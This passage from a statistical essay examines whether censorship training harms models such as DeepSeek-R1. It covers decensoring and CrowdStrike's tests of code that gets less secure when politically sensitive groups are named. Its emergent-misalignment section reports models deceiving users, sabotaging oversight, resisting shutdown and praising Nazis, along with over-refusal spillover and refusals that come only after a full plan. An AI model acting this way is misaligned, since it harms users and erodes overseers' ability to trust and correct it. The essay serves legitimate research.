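According to Huawei, all this cost less than 1% of R1's performance. The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025* names the benchmarks as MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval, a set of Chinese multiple-choice exam questions. (Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, describes the third as a test of "counterfactual text generation", which is probably a misunderstanding of C-Eval.)

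This comparison has one advantage over the one with R1 1776. It measures the effect of adding suppression, so any damage should lower the score, even if it can't be reversed. But R1 was already censored. Huawei reported that the new model scored 83% on an overall measure of safety and beat rivals including R1 by 8% to 15%. If those are percentage points, the original R1 already scored between 68% and 75%. The comparison is therefore between a restricted model and a more restricted one, and any damage from DeepSeek's own training would be present in both.

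The choice of benchmarks is a bigger weakness, because none of the three needs very long reasoning. MMLU and C-Eval mainly test knowledge, and GSM8K's problems take only a few steps. Baseline scores in *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) show that extended reasoning adds little on GSM8K. A chat model with 4 billion weights and no separate reasoning solved 93.4% of the problems, compared with 95.0% for the reasoning model of the same size and 96.7% for a reasoning model with 80 billion weights.

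The gap between the two small models was much wider on HumanEval's programming tasks, where the chat model scored 73.8% and the reasoning model 87.2%. This comparison doesn't directly measure what reasoning adds, because the models differ in training and a chat model can still work through a sum in its answer. Still, a model could lose much of its ability to reason at length and drop only a point or two on GSM8K.

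Huawei's result makes a large loss of knowledge or basic arithmetic unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the model can still follow an argument for 10,000 tokens. AIME or lineage-bench with 64 people would have been a harder test. Huawei's training examples also included reasoning, so even a perfect score would not show that training on refusals with empty thoughts leaves reasoning undamaged.

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom, who gave a different model the same name, used harder tests and found only small losses. But their training didn't add much refusal. Across the seven models, the average refusal rate on risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. (They report the rise as 18.39%, but their averages imply 8.39 points.) R1's rate rose by 13.4 points. The small losses suggest that moderate safety training of this kind does little damage to reasoning, but a developer who wants a model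 to avoid a topic almost entirely may have to change the model more.

### Why compression spoils the comparison

In November 2025 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released DeepSeek R1 Slim, a smaller, decensored version of R1. *Quantum physicists have shrunk and “de-censored” DeepSeek R1* (2025) reports that it is 55% smaller. In *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), Multiverse Computing says it cut more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion weights, removed the political restrictions, and then put the model through an "extensive healing process" to restore its accuracy.

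Multiverse reports "minimal accuracy loss" on six benchmarks but gives no scores. Even exact scores would be hard to interpret, because removing nearly half of the weights or more could lower accuracy, and further training could raise it again. If undoing the censorship had raised R1's reasoning score by two points and compression had lowered it by two, Slim would match the original and the comparison would not show the improvement. If Slim scored lower, the censorship could still have been harmful, because compression might have caused the whole drop.

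The evidence lacks a comparison between Multiverse's Slim and a model compressed and retrained in the same way but with the censorship left in. Any difference between those two models would be easier to attribute to decensoring.

The six benchmarks would also be poor tests of long reasoning. MMLU and GSM8K have the weaknesses already described. Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which noun a word in a sentence refers to, HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. MMLU-Pro is harder, but none of the six covers competition mathematics or programming. If the company's reported scores are accurate, Slim is evidence that a company can shrink R1 and remove its censorship without ruining its everyday performance, but it is hardly evidence of how the censorship had affected R1's reasoning.

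### Decensoring without changing the weights

García-Ferrero and colleagues, also at Multiverse, avoided this problem in another set of experiments by keeping the models at full size and not retraining them. They used steering, which adds a small correction to a model's internal activations while it writes. They chose the correction to make the models less likely to refuse political questions.

The table gives results, in per cent, for two reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The political prompts are 340 questions about China. Some could count as harmful, so the researchers considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% a reasonable target. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a minimum number of words.

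| Test | 80B, original | 80B, steered | 4B, original | 4B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts refused | 92.4 | 23.8 | 81.5 | 34.7 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| HumanEval | 95.7 | 93.9 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| IFEval | 88.5 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 76.9 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| MMLU-Pro health | 75.1 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
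| MMLU-Pro philosophy | 73.0 | 69.5 | 55.3 | 57.1 |

If an active tendency to avoid politics had been interfering with the models' other work, turning it down should have improved that work, but there is no clear sign that it did. The 4B model's gains on IFEval and philosophy are small enough to be chance, and most of its other scores hardly changed. The 80B model answered 89 fewer of the 969 engineering questions correctly. That drop is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is very probably real.

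The steering itself is the most likely cause. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried eight versions of it on the 80B model, and all of them lowered the engineering score, by between 2 and 9 points. The version that removed the most refusals also lowered the score the most. Steering alters the activations at every token, so small disturbances may have more chances to cause an error in a long calculation, though the researchers did not test this explanation. A decensoring method that lowers the score in one subject by nine points could easily hide a benefit of one or two points.

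The model card for Multiverse Computing's decensored 80B model, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, describes benchmark performance as "effectively unchanged". That is hard to reconcile with the engineering result unless the released model used different settings.

Another limitation is that steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it could not restore a skill that censorship training had overwritten. The experiment can at most show that no avoidance response that steering could switch off was making the models perform much worse.

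The researchers then reversed the correction to make the 80B model refuse more. They tested it on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service was collapsing, and on 100 ordinary prompts about other subjects. The model normally refused 25% of the political questions. Steering raised that to nearly 50% with little effect on the ordinary prompts, and to 72% with a modest rise in refusals there. When the researchers tried to make the model refuse every political question, it also refused most of the ordinary prompts.

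This is clear spillover, but it is over-refusal, and the researchers did not measure reasoning in the refusing model. Training might not have the same effect. Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan training, for example, lowered the model's mathematics score only slightly. Training can teach a model when to refuse, while this kind of steering intervenes in the same way on every prompt.

### Decensored models in 2026

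*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that two companies compared newer Qwen models with decensored versions in October 2026. The original Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions, while Interpretic AI's edited version censored 4. That test covered only political answers, so it provides no evidence about reasoning on other subjects.

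The other company, Hirundo, reported an apparent improvement in code security after decensoring Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model that does not write a separate chain of thought. The original model wrote less secure code when its instructions named certain clients, including an American defence contractor and a Hong Kong pro-democracy group. After Hirundo trained the model to drop its political behaviour, the three security gaps it had highlighted were no longer statistically significant. On the company's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

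A gap can lose statistical significance without disappearing, and in another comparison the decensored model still wrote significantly less secure code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo chose the programming task because it showed the clearest gap of 11, and selecting a gap this way tends to exaggerate its size. The company publishes the decensored model, and as of 1 November nobody outside the company had repeated the test.

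On the ten remaining programming tasks, the decensored model produced working programs, and programs with exploitable faults, at about the same rates as the original. If political training had damaged the model's programming in general, and the new training had undone that damage, the decensored model should have done better on these tasks too. The results fit a narrower problem, in which the name of a client makes the code worse without damaging the model's underlying skill.

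## Unrelated tasks that mention a restricted topic

Some damage may appear only when a prompt names a sensitive place or group, such as Tibet. Ordinary benchmarks would miss it because their questions don't mention such subjects. The American security company CrowdStrike ran the best-known test for this kind of damage. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure programs when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, even though they were unrelated to the programming.

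### How CrowdStrike tested R1

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. It put a one-line instruction before each task, telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The instruction usually also said who the code was for, by giving a context ("for a financial institution"), a political reference ("based in Tibet"), or both. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the instruction. Its published list is consistent with every combination of 12 contexts and 9 political references, counting "none" as an option in each, plus 13 named organisations.

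Each model received every task five times with each version of the instruction, for a total of 250 responses per version and 30,250 per model. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 without DeepSeek's app or servers, so no DeepSeek filter outside the model could have affected the results.

Another language model judged the code, scoring each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen responses by the same rules. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, with an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of the judge's alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable programs it catches.)

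R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about one more vulnerable program in every twelve. The relative increase is 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and that a distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1 often had even stronger biases. It gives no figures for either claim.

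### Refusals after a full plan

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 Washington Post report on what appears to be the same experiment. According to that report, R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State militant group and did not refuse outright for any other region or cause.

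In the Falun Gong refusals that CrowdStrike examined, R1 reasoned through the task before refusing. It sometimes wrote that the group was sensitive and that helping might be against policy, then added "Let me focus on the technical aspects." It went on to write a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code, but its whole answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal must come from the model's weights.

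R1 usually leaves its reasoning empty when asked direct political questions, but on these programming tasks it had already done much of the work before it refused. These are over-refusals rather than evidence that the model lost programming skill.

Refusals also make the vulnerability rates harder to interpret. If CrowdStrike counted a refusal as secure code, frequent refusals would hide a fall in quality. If it left refusals out, the remaining programs might come from tasks that were easier or harder than the full set. CrowdStrike doesn't explain which it did.

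### The PayPal code and the Uyghur website

CrowdStrike illustrates the effect with a request for PHP code to handle PayPal payments. When the request had no added phrase, R1 wrote a secure, ready-to-use program. When the instructions said the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the program, where anyone able to read the code could copy them. The program also extracted users' data insecurely and wasn't valid PHP, yet R1 wrote that it followed "PayPal's best practices".

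But one pair of programs is weak evidence. Even if R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with or without the phrase, about 15% of pairs (0.81 × 0.19) would have a secure program without it and a vulnerable one with it. The added phrase also changed two things at once, by mentioning both a bank and Tibet.

In a follow-up study, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for Uyghurs, in a longer prompt with several trigger words. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form, a database and an administrator's panel, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. In 35% of the attempts, R1 either didn't hash the passwords (scramble them to protect them if someone steals the database) or hashed them insecurely.

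CrowdStrike then asked for websites for a football fan club. Those sites also had flaws, but much less severe ones. VentureBeat wrote that the flaws "disappeared" in a neutral version, which goes further than CrowdStrike's account. The contrast is more convincing than the PayPal example because CrowdStrike repeated the test, but the company doesn't report how many sites it generated or how the fan-club sites scored.

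### How strong the Tibet result is

A rate of 27.2% is 68 vulnerable responses out of 250. Assuming that the 19% also comes from 250 responses, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250 + 0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.0375

or 3.75 percentage points. The gap of 8.2 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 16 points. If the phrase made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

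That would be reasonable evidence if CrowdStrike had planned a single comparison, but it had 120 phrases to compare with the plain instruction. Even if none of them mattered, about three or four would differ from it by this much by chance. The Tibet rate would have had to be about 33% to pass the usual strict correction (Bonferroni), which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The effect could still be real, but its size is probably exaggerated because CrowdStrike chose which combination to report after seeing the results. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, similarly suspected that the company had picked a particularly bad case.

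The choice of baseline is a bigger problem, because some of the increase may come from the industrial control system rather than from Tibet. The Washington Post's figures make it possible to separate the two.

| Who the code was for | Vulnerable responses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| No one named | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | Washington Post |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
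| An industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | Washington Post |

If these figures come from the same data, adding Tibet to the request raised the rate by 4.4 points, or 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The increase for Islamic State was 19.3 points, which is about 3.4 standard errors if R1 refused 61% of those requests and CrowdStrike left the refusals out.

The judge could also have created part of the gap. It misjudged about 8 of the 85 responses in the check, and random mistakes would tend to shrink a real difference between phrases. But the word "Tibet" or "Uyghur" in a program's comments or page titles might have made the judge more likely to flag the program as insecure. If it wrongly flagged 5% of secure programs written under the plain instruction and 15% of those written for Tibet, that alone would add about 8 points to the Tibet rate. With fewer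 than one human rating per phrase, CrowdStrike could not have detected such a bias.

CrowdStrike has the data for a much better test. If each political reference appeared with 12 contexts, there are about 3,000 responses for each of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and another 3,000 with no political reference. Refusals aside, the standard error for a comparison between two of these groups would be only about one point, so a real difference of 4 points would be obvious. CrowdStrike hasn't published the vulnerability rates for these pooled groups, or the Western models' rates with the same phrases. Its statement that the three subjects led to significantly worse code may be correct, but readers can't check it or tell how large the effect was.

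### Why a name might make code worse

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It conjectures that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with negative things, so that it does worse work whenever they appear. The company considers this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly.

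Another possibility is that a tendency to refuse interferes with the model's work even when it doesn't refuse. R1's Falun Gong traces include sentences about ethics and policy in the middle of a programming problem, which could distract the model from details such as checking a password. If so, R1 should write its worst code for groups it often refuses to help. The high rate for Islamic State fits this explanation. A real effect for Tibet would fit less well, because R1 did not refuse those requests, though it could still have a tendency to refuse them.

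Ordinary pretraining, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, could also be the cause. Much of what people write about Islamic State concerns violence and hacking, and articles about Tibet or the Uyghurs often mention surveillance and cyberattacks. Code from regions such as Tibet may also be of lower quality in the training data, according to the Washington Post report. R1 could have learned such associations without any political training. They would explain why the largest published effect concerns Islamic State, which is hated almost everywhere, though safety training against terrorism could explain that too.

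*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) offers indirect evidence against the pretraining explanation. It compares seven families of models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and attributes geopolitical bias to post-training. But it studies political preferences, not programming, and a model could learn a political opinion and an association with bad code at different stages.

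The effect might not depend on politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from programming prompts and found that some removals significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. Adding a phrase could plausibly have the same effect. The fairest comparison for "based in Tibet" is therefore an equally long phrase about an uncontroversial place, rather than no phrase.

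Running CrowdStrike's prompts on the decensored R1 1776 would help separate these explanations, because it shares R1's pretraining and nearly all of its later training. If R1 1776 still wrote worse code for clients in Tibet than for neutral clients, the most likely cause would be pretraining or the wording of the prompt. If the refusals disappeared but the gap in code quality remained, a tendency to refuse probably wouldn't explain it.

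If both disappeared, the cause would probably be R1's political training, but the test could not show whether the training worked through negative associations or a tendency to refuse. R1's reasoning traces could help distinguish the two. A tendency to refuse should produce vulnerable programs mostly in responses where R1 hesitated over whether to help, while negative associations should make the code worse even when R1 never hesitated.

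The test would need about 3,000 responses from each model with the political reference, and as many without it, to reliably detect that a 4.4-point gap in R1 had vanished in R1 1776. CrowdStrike's full set of prompts provides roughly that many. Nobody appears to have published such a test or independently repeated the original experiment on R1.

### Tests on newer models

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the US government, comes closest to replicating CrowdStrike's test. In May 2026 the firm tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using almost the same one-line instruction as CrowdStrike. The 26 phrases it added included a financial institution based in Tibet, a Uyghur human rights group and a Falun Gong organisation, with a football fan club among the neutral controls. One of the eight tasks was writing PHP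 code for PayPal payments.

Booz Allen mainly reports how vulnerability scores changed when the code was for a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 130%, MiniMax M2.5's by 20% and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5%. Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. These are relative changes with no margins of error. According to its technical appendix, the firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That averages fewer than eight runs for each combination of the five models and 27 versions of the instruction, so the small changes for DeepSeek and MiniMax mean very little. Qwen3-Coder's change is harder to dismiss, but its precision is unknown.

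The report also says that subjects such as Taiwanese independence led to stronger refusals or noticeably more vulnerable code. It gives no vulnerability rates for Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's newer model has the weakness that CrowdStrike reported in R1.

A US federal agency is not a restricted topic in the way Falun Gong is, and the two studies disagree about American clients. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for them. A general tendency in Chinese models to sabotage America would not produce that result. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and it calls its results "a snapshot in time from a single experiment". It recommends banning Chinese models from US government work. Help Net Security's *The security questions around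 Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that the firm sells AI evaluation services.

Two reasoning traces bear on the idea that a tendency to refuse disrupts a model's work. Unlike R1, DeepSeek V4-Pro argued for its refusal in its reasoning. Asked to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, it reasoned that the group was banned in China and that it would be better to decline. MiniMax M2.5, asked for air-defence software, quoted a rule against military assistance in its reasoning but then wrote the code. That code had more faults than usual, including six references to software packages that do not exist. The faults are consistent with a partly suppressed refusal disrupting the work, but this is only one response, and the military request may simply have been harder.

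The four Chinese models' refusal rates don't match the changes in their code quality very well. On tasks for the US government that touched on Chinese politics, MiniMax refused 80% of the time, Qwen3-Coder 54%, Kimi 32% and DeepSeek 8%. If a stronger tendency to refuse meant worse code, vulnerabilities should have increased most in MiniMax, and more in Kimi than in DeepSeek. But the refusal rates and code quality results come from different tasks, so the mismatch is only mild evidence against that explanation.

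Hirundo has come closest to running the test still needed for R1 1776. It gave Qwen3-Coder the same prompts before and after decensoring it. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how each version repeatedly built a web service that stored users' private secrets, with only the named client changing. Hirundo then ran the services and attacked them with ready-made exploits rather than asking a language model to score them, which removed the risk that a judge might react to the client's name.

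The original model produced 190 services for each client. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that attacks succeeded against 70% of the services for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the services for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third of those for neutral clients. When the prompt also asked for secure code, attacks succeeded against 74% of the US contractor's services and 59% of the neutral clients'. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, notes that even the better results are poor, so anyone using this code would need other safeguards.

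The samples are too small to support Hirundo's claim that the loss of all three gaps after decensoring proves the weakness is in the weights. The gap between the two defence contractors is about 2.3 standard errors in the original model. But the claim depends on how much the gap changed, which is less certain because it is calculated from four measured rates instead of two. The standard error of that change is about 7 points, so even a fall from 11 points to zero would be only 1.6 standard errors.

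The decensored model still did worse for the US defence contractor than for a neutral client in only one comparison. Hirundo interprets this as an effect of the type of organisation rather than the country. If so, the words "defence contractor" can make this model's code worse for reasons unrelated to Chinese political training.

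## Whether narrow suppression can change a model's conduct broadly

CrowdStrike suggested that the weak code DeepSeek-R1 wrote for politically sensitive groups might be a case of emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. If training a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square had this effect, the model might give dangerous advice or lie about unrelated subjects, which would not show up on a mathematics benchmark. Several teams have shown that narrow training can have such broad effects, but nearly all of them trained models to do harm rather than to refuse.

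### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for simple Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to programming. Evans, one of the researchers, gives examples of the answers in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, the model wrote that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. In other answers, it praised Nazis or gave advice that would injure anyone who followed it.

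Most answers were still normal. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which ones drew interesting answers.

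The team also trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, and another from insecure code that the user had requested for a reason such as teaching a security class. The third learned to comply with harmful requests, as a "jailbroken" model does. None gave more than a trivial number of misaligned answers to the eight questions. The model trained on undisclosed security holes also still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

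The intent implied by the training examples seems to matter. Training on secure code didn't cause the spread, though secure code is as narrow a subject as insecure code. The teaching examples didn't cause it either, though they contained almost the same faulty code. The main difference was whether the assistant was harming a user who didn't know it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) later changed the implied intent in a different way, by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removing it for testing. The models still learned the narrow bad behaviour, but the broad misbehaviour fell substantially. A plausible reason is that the instruction already accounted for the bad answers, so training changed the model's default behaviour less.

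The contrast between harmful and educational code is less clear in smaller models. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set separately, and 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the harmful code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational code. The model may have been too small to distinguish the two intents, or the misalignment rates may have been too low to measure the effect of intent.

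### How common the effect is

The effect has been reproduced, but most of the open models tested didn't show it consistently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two models were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The larger effect was in DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size as R1.

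Broad misalignment also occurs with other training data and in smaller models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, while training it on the correct advice did not. The paper also cites work in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

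The broadest comparison so far is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, wrong financial advice and flattery. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 items, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

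Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. Deception was the most consistent problem, rising in every model, though by almost nothing in Qwen3.8-27B. It was also the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. Gemma-4-31B had an average Δ of only 0.079 but a Δ of 0.425 for deception. A model that deceived on half the test items beforehand would, with that Δ, deceive on about 71%.

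Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because the researchers trained it with LoRA, which left an important part of the computation in 48 of its 64 layers untouched. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

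### Reasoning models

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned even if the model writes out a chain of thought. Evans describes early work in which the team fine-tuned a reasoning model on harmful medical advice with its reasoning switched off, then switched the reasoning back on for testing. The model was misaligned on the usual unrelated questions. When told it was about to be shut down, it suggested a command that might not have worked, and its chain of thought described a plan to deceive the user. It did not always state such plans openly.

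Chua, Betley and colleagues published the full results in *Thought Crime* (2025). According to Schreiber and Goldstein, about 42% of answers from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B. The effect of narrow training on a single reasoning model can therefore range from no change to misalignment in almost half of its answers, depending on what the training teaches.

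The harmful answers in the medical training are a much more likely cause of the model's misalignment than the missing reasoning. The model did learn to answer without thinking first, which resembles thought suppression, but training on similar bad advice also misaligns chat models, which have no separate reasoning to suppress.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these cases, even though it was learning from its own attempts rather than from text written by a model prompted to be wrong. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought. The retrained versions sometimes mentioned another character instead, such as a "bad boy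 persona" or "AntiGPT".

In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded a model for cheating on real programming problems. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it deceived more, made up more facts and sabotaged human oversight more often. A model can therefore become less honest without showing the exaggerated malice seen in the original experiment.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

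One explanation is that harmful training strengthens a character the model can already imitate. Language models learn from text by and about all sorts of people, including villains. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to hide a security hole in a beginner's code, so training a model to hide such holes could also make it more likely to imitate a malicious character in its other responses.

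Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into separate features, and compared the features before and after training on bad advice. One feature that became more active usually responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions' activations made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar results in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and traced the features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful schemes.

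Nadaf tested the same idea during training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same text after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how its activations differed. When he blocked the main directions of difference throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But blocking the main directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the broad effect can be removed separately.

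A model could in principle learn to give bad advice on one subject and stay the same elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) taught a model to do this, but only by adding a penalty based on KL divergence. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which fitted the training data better and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the model. Evans also gives a simpler reason, which is that when every training example is harmful, nothing in the data rewards the model for behaving well on other subjects.

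Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a single evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data, using the original model's activations:

distance = 1 − cos(activations for the prompt, average activations for the training prompts)

After training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero before training. Misalignment fell by about half on average when the training examples were rewritten from advice into code, or from code into advice, with the same content. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical advice and from insecure code had a cosine similarity of about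 −0.04, so they were almost unrelated.

These findings fit a weaker version of the character explanation, in which a model learns different bad characters from different data and uses them most on prompts that resemble the training examples. They suggest that any change in conduct from topic suppression would be strongest on related political subjects and weakest on unrelated ones such as geometry.

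### The argument from analogy

The case for expecting the same from topic suppression is an argument in three steps:

1. Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks.
2. Topic suppression is training on a narrow task.
3. Topic suppression may therefore change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

In the experiments, narrow training changed conduct broadly for some models and some data. This gives only very weak support to the idea that suppression would do the same, because training on secure code is also narrow and its effects did not spread. Broad change would be likely only if suppression resembled the kinds of narrow training whose effects do spread.

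*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) makes a similar argument about another trained response, models' denials that they have preferences or experiences. DeTure analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models, many of which made such denials. The paper treats these denials as trained misreports and concludes that a model taught to give them can't be trusted to report accurately about itself on any other matter. Models that denied having preferences at the start of a conversation were four to six times as likely to deny having experiences later. But both denials concern the same subject, and DeTure did not test whether the models were less truthful about anything else. People also dispute whether the denials are false, whereas a security hole is plainly present in the code.

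### What a refusal has in common with sabotage

The character explanation gives a rough way to compare suppression with harmful training. Suppose that a training example shifts the balance between a malicious character and a helpful one according to how likely each would be to write the reply:

new odds of malice = old odds × P(reply | malicious) ÷ P(reply | helpful)

Training doesn't actually calculate these odds, but the formula fits the results of the original control experiments. A malicious programmer is more likely than a well-meaning one to hide a security hole in code, so a hidden hole raises the odds of malice. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, so the odds hardly change.

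Training a model to refuse openly should, if anything, make malice less likely. A cautious assistant is more likely than a malicious one to say "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The reply makes it clear to users that they are not getting an answer, and it contains no false claims about the subject. If this behaviour spreads, the obvious result is more refusals. The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model, for example, came to refuse most harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

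A set answer resembles harmful training data more than a refusal does. When a model replies that there is no "Taiwan issue", it presents a one-sided or false account as plain information, which is closer to the subtly incorrect advice that misaligned GPT-4o. An answer that leaves out facts present in the model's own reasoning is even closer to the hidden security hole, since the user can't tell that anything is missing. R1 gave set answers far more often than refusals in Naseh and colleagues' collection, so the comparison with harmful training is stronger for R1 than for a model that only refuses.

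Even so, the character most likely to recite a set answer is probably a government spokesperson, not a villain. Training on set answers might then lead a model to adopt an official tone and defend the authorities on other topics, rather than cause broadly harmful behaviour. This would fit the CEIAS finding that Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes switched to official Chinese messaging on questions about other countries, although nobody has traced that behaviour to a feature inside the models.

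Refusals may also spread to other topics that share the same reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal directions behind different kinds of refusal in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The directions corresponded much more to the reason the model gave than to the topic of the prompt. If the same holds for political training, a model that learns to refuse questions about Tibet because they are "sensitive" might also refuse other questions that it represents as sensitive.

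The best reason to think that narrow suppression might change a model's conduct broadly is that harmless-looking training data can be unsafe. Domingues and colleagues list earlier experiments in which training on unpopular tastes in art and music, or on toilet humour, produced some broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues also warn that incorrect training data that looks innocuous could get past safeguards meant to catch malicious data. A refusal's harmless appearance therefore doesn't show that training on thousands of them is safe.

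### Diluting the narrow lesson

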